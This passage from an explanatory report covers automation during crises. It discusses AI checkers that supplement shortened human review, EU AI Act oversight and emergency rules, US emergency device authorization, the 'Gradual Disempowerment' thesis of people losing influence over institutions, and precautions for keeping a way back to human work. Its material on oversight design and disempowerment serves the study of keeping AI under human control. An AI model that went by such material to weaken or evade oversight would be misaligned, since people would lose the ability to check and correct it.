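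An AI checker makes up for lost human review time only if it catches enough of the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 70 of every 100 errors when they have 4.8 minutes per decision, but only 40 when they have 1.7 minutes. The office cuts their time to 1.7 minutes and adds an AI checker that catches 60 of every 100. If the AI is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the reviewers do, it finds 36 of the 60 errors they miss. Together they catch 76, more than the 70 caught with the longer reviews. But if the AI's 60 include all 40 that the reviewers catch, the total is only 60, fewer than before.

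The second case is more likely when reviewers and the AI miss the same difficult errors, or when reviewers stop looking for anything the AI hasn't flagged. An AI that checks its own work, or the work of a similar model, may also miss the errors that were missed the first time.

An AI checker that catches more errors doesn't preserve people's ability to take over. An office could make fewer mistakes than ever and still have nobody who can decide a case when the system is down. Accuracy and the ability to take over need separate tests, because good accuracy results may lead managers to stop paying for people who can do the work by hand.

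### What the law requires in normal times

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit legal duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets public benefits (listed in the act's Annex III) or that forms part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). The AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to

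- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Some exceptions apply to police, border control and asylum.

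The act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and doesn't require an employer to keep staff who can work without the system. The benefit office could have trained reviewers and a stop button and still allow 1.7 minutes per decision, though a regulator might judge that this is not effective oversight.

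Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed Article 14 without changing it. The article will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028, to the products in Annex I. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

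The delay matters for systems that organizations install in a hurry, because a high-risk system already in use when the rules take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities lose that exemption on August 2, 2030. A private employer that installs high-risk software during a crisis in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14, while one that waits until 2028 would have to comply. The exemption could make it cheaper for the first employer to keep its software than to replace it.

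### What the law allows in emergencies

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems will normally have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the act's requirements, before anyone uses them. *Article 46*, which has applied since August 2, 2026, lets national authorities allow a system into use before that assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting people's lives and health, the environment or key infrastructure. A staff shortage is not enough by itself, though it might qualify if it put lives at risk.

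The exception applies only if the authority first concludes that the system meets the act's main requirements, including human oversight, so an emergency can delay the paperwork without waiving oversight. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, though the article sets no maximum. Other EU countries and the European Commission have 15 days to object.

In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. The rule is strong as written, but it can't always undo the harm. For example, deleting a list of suspects doesn't undo a search that police have already made.

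Article 46 has little effect for now, because the requirements covered by the assessment don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Medical devices and other regulated products are subject to the emergency rules in their own laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) created emergency procedures for several other kinds of product, including machinery, and has applied since May 2026.

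In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize unapproved medical devices after the government declares certain kinds of public health emergency. The FDA needs evidence that the device may be effective, a lower standard than for ordinary approval. The device's likely benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative available. The authorization ends when the government ends the declaration or the FDA revokes it.

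Emergency permission to use a device or program is temporary in both the EU and the United States. But neither the EU article nor the American authorization requires a hospital or agency to keep the staff it would need when that permission expires. If those staff have left, officials may have to choose between extending the permission and closing the service.

### Could people lose influence over whole institutions?

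The risk may extend beyond individual workplaces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradual adoption of AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and government until they can't get it back, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile machine.

The argument assumes that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, people have less to bargain with. In the economy, they would lose both jobs and a say in decisions. In culture, AI would produce much of what people read and watch, and could exploit their weaknesses. In politics, a state run largely by AI could be efficient but have little reason to listen to its citizens. Each change would reinforce the others, because people with less economic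 power find it harder to defend their political power.

After the Black Death, many workers in western Europe gained better terms because employers needed them and they could go elsewhere. If AI can fill the vacant jobs in the next shortage, the remaining workers may gain much less. Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives are enough even without a shock, since an organization that refuses to use cheaper and better AI may lose out to one that does.

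Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance. In the story, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Conflict over AI could therefore slow, redirect or reverse its spread. The conflict could also do serious harm, and it might break out before the most advanced AI exists because people expect that AI to arrive.

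The riots of 1830 give this objection some support, since they made many English farmers stop using their threshing machines. But resistance only delayed the machines, which came back once farms needed more labor. It had worked partly because the farmers lived close to the laborers, who could burn their barns. People have less chance to resist when they don't know that a program has decided their case.

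*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future and doesn't measure how much influence people have lost. The workplace evidence fits one of its steps, since people examined a smaller share of the work as automation grew. But the software company's managers chose that arrangement and could change it. For people to lose influence over a whole society, many organizations would have to lose that choice at about the same time.

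### Keeping a way back

Employers and governments can take several precautions when they automate in a crisis. The evidence for them is mostly indirect.

**Retained staff.** An employer can keep some people who still do the job. Suppose a firm automates nine of ten jobs and keeps one worker, who costs 25,000 a year more than a machine would. If the firm has to go back to human workers, it saves the 60,000 it would have spent replacing that worker. If the worker can also train nine new hires, bringing in each of them costs 30,000 instead of 60,000, and the total saving is 60,000 + 9 × 30,000 = 330,000. Keeping the worker then pays off if the chance of having to go back in a given year is above about 8 percent. The threshold is lower if the worker also catches the machine's mistakes. But a firm that automated because it couldn't find workers may have nobody to retain, and one person can't keep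 a service running while the others train.

Retained staff need to do the work by hand often enough to stay good at it. The Polish study is discouraging because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period. If they lost skill, that much practice didn't prevent it, and if they were only rushed or less attentive, more practice might not help. It therefore makes sense to measure how well people perform without the system, not just how many hours they spend without it.

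An expiry date on an emergency system makes the employer decide whether to keep it, rather than keep it by default. Managers who expect the system to go also have a reason to keep their staff. But deadlines can move, as the EU's postponement of Article 14 shows. A deadline works best if the employer has to show, well before it arrives, that people could take over again.

An organization can decide in advance what will make it slow down or bring people back. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, deciding beforehand which changes can go through without a person, and tracking the code that people no longer review. At the company they studied, an alarm tied to reversals would never have gone off, but one set to go off when people reviewed less than 80 percent of changes would have.

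A trigger works only if someone has the authority to act on it even when doing so is inconvenient. In the benefit office, keeping to 4.8 minutes per decision would mean issuing only 700 decisions a day when the software could produce 2,000. With families waiting for money, managers might reasonably let the simplest cases through unchecked. They could still have reviewers check a random sample of those cases, which would show how often the software is wrong and give the reviewers regular practice judging cases themselves.
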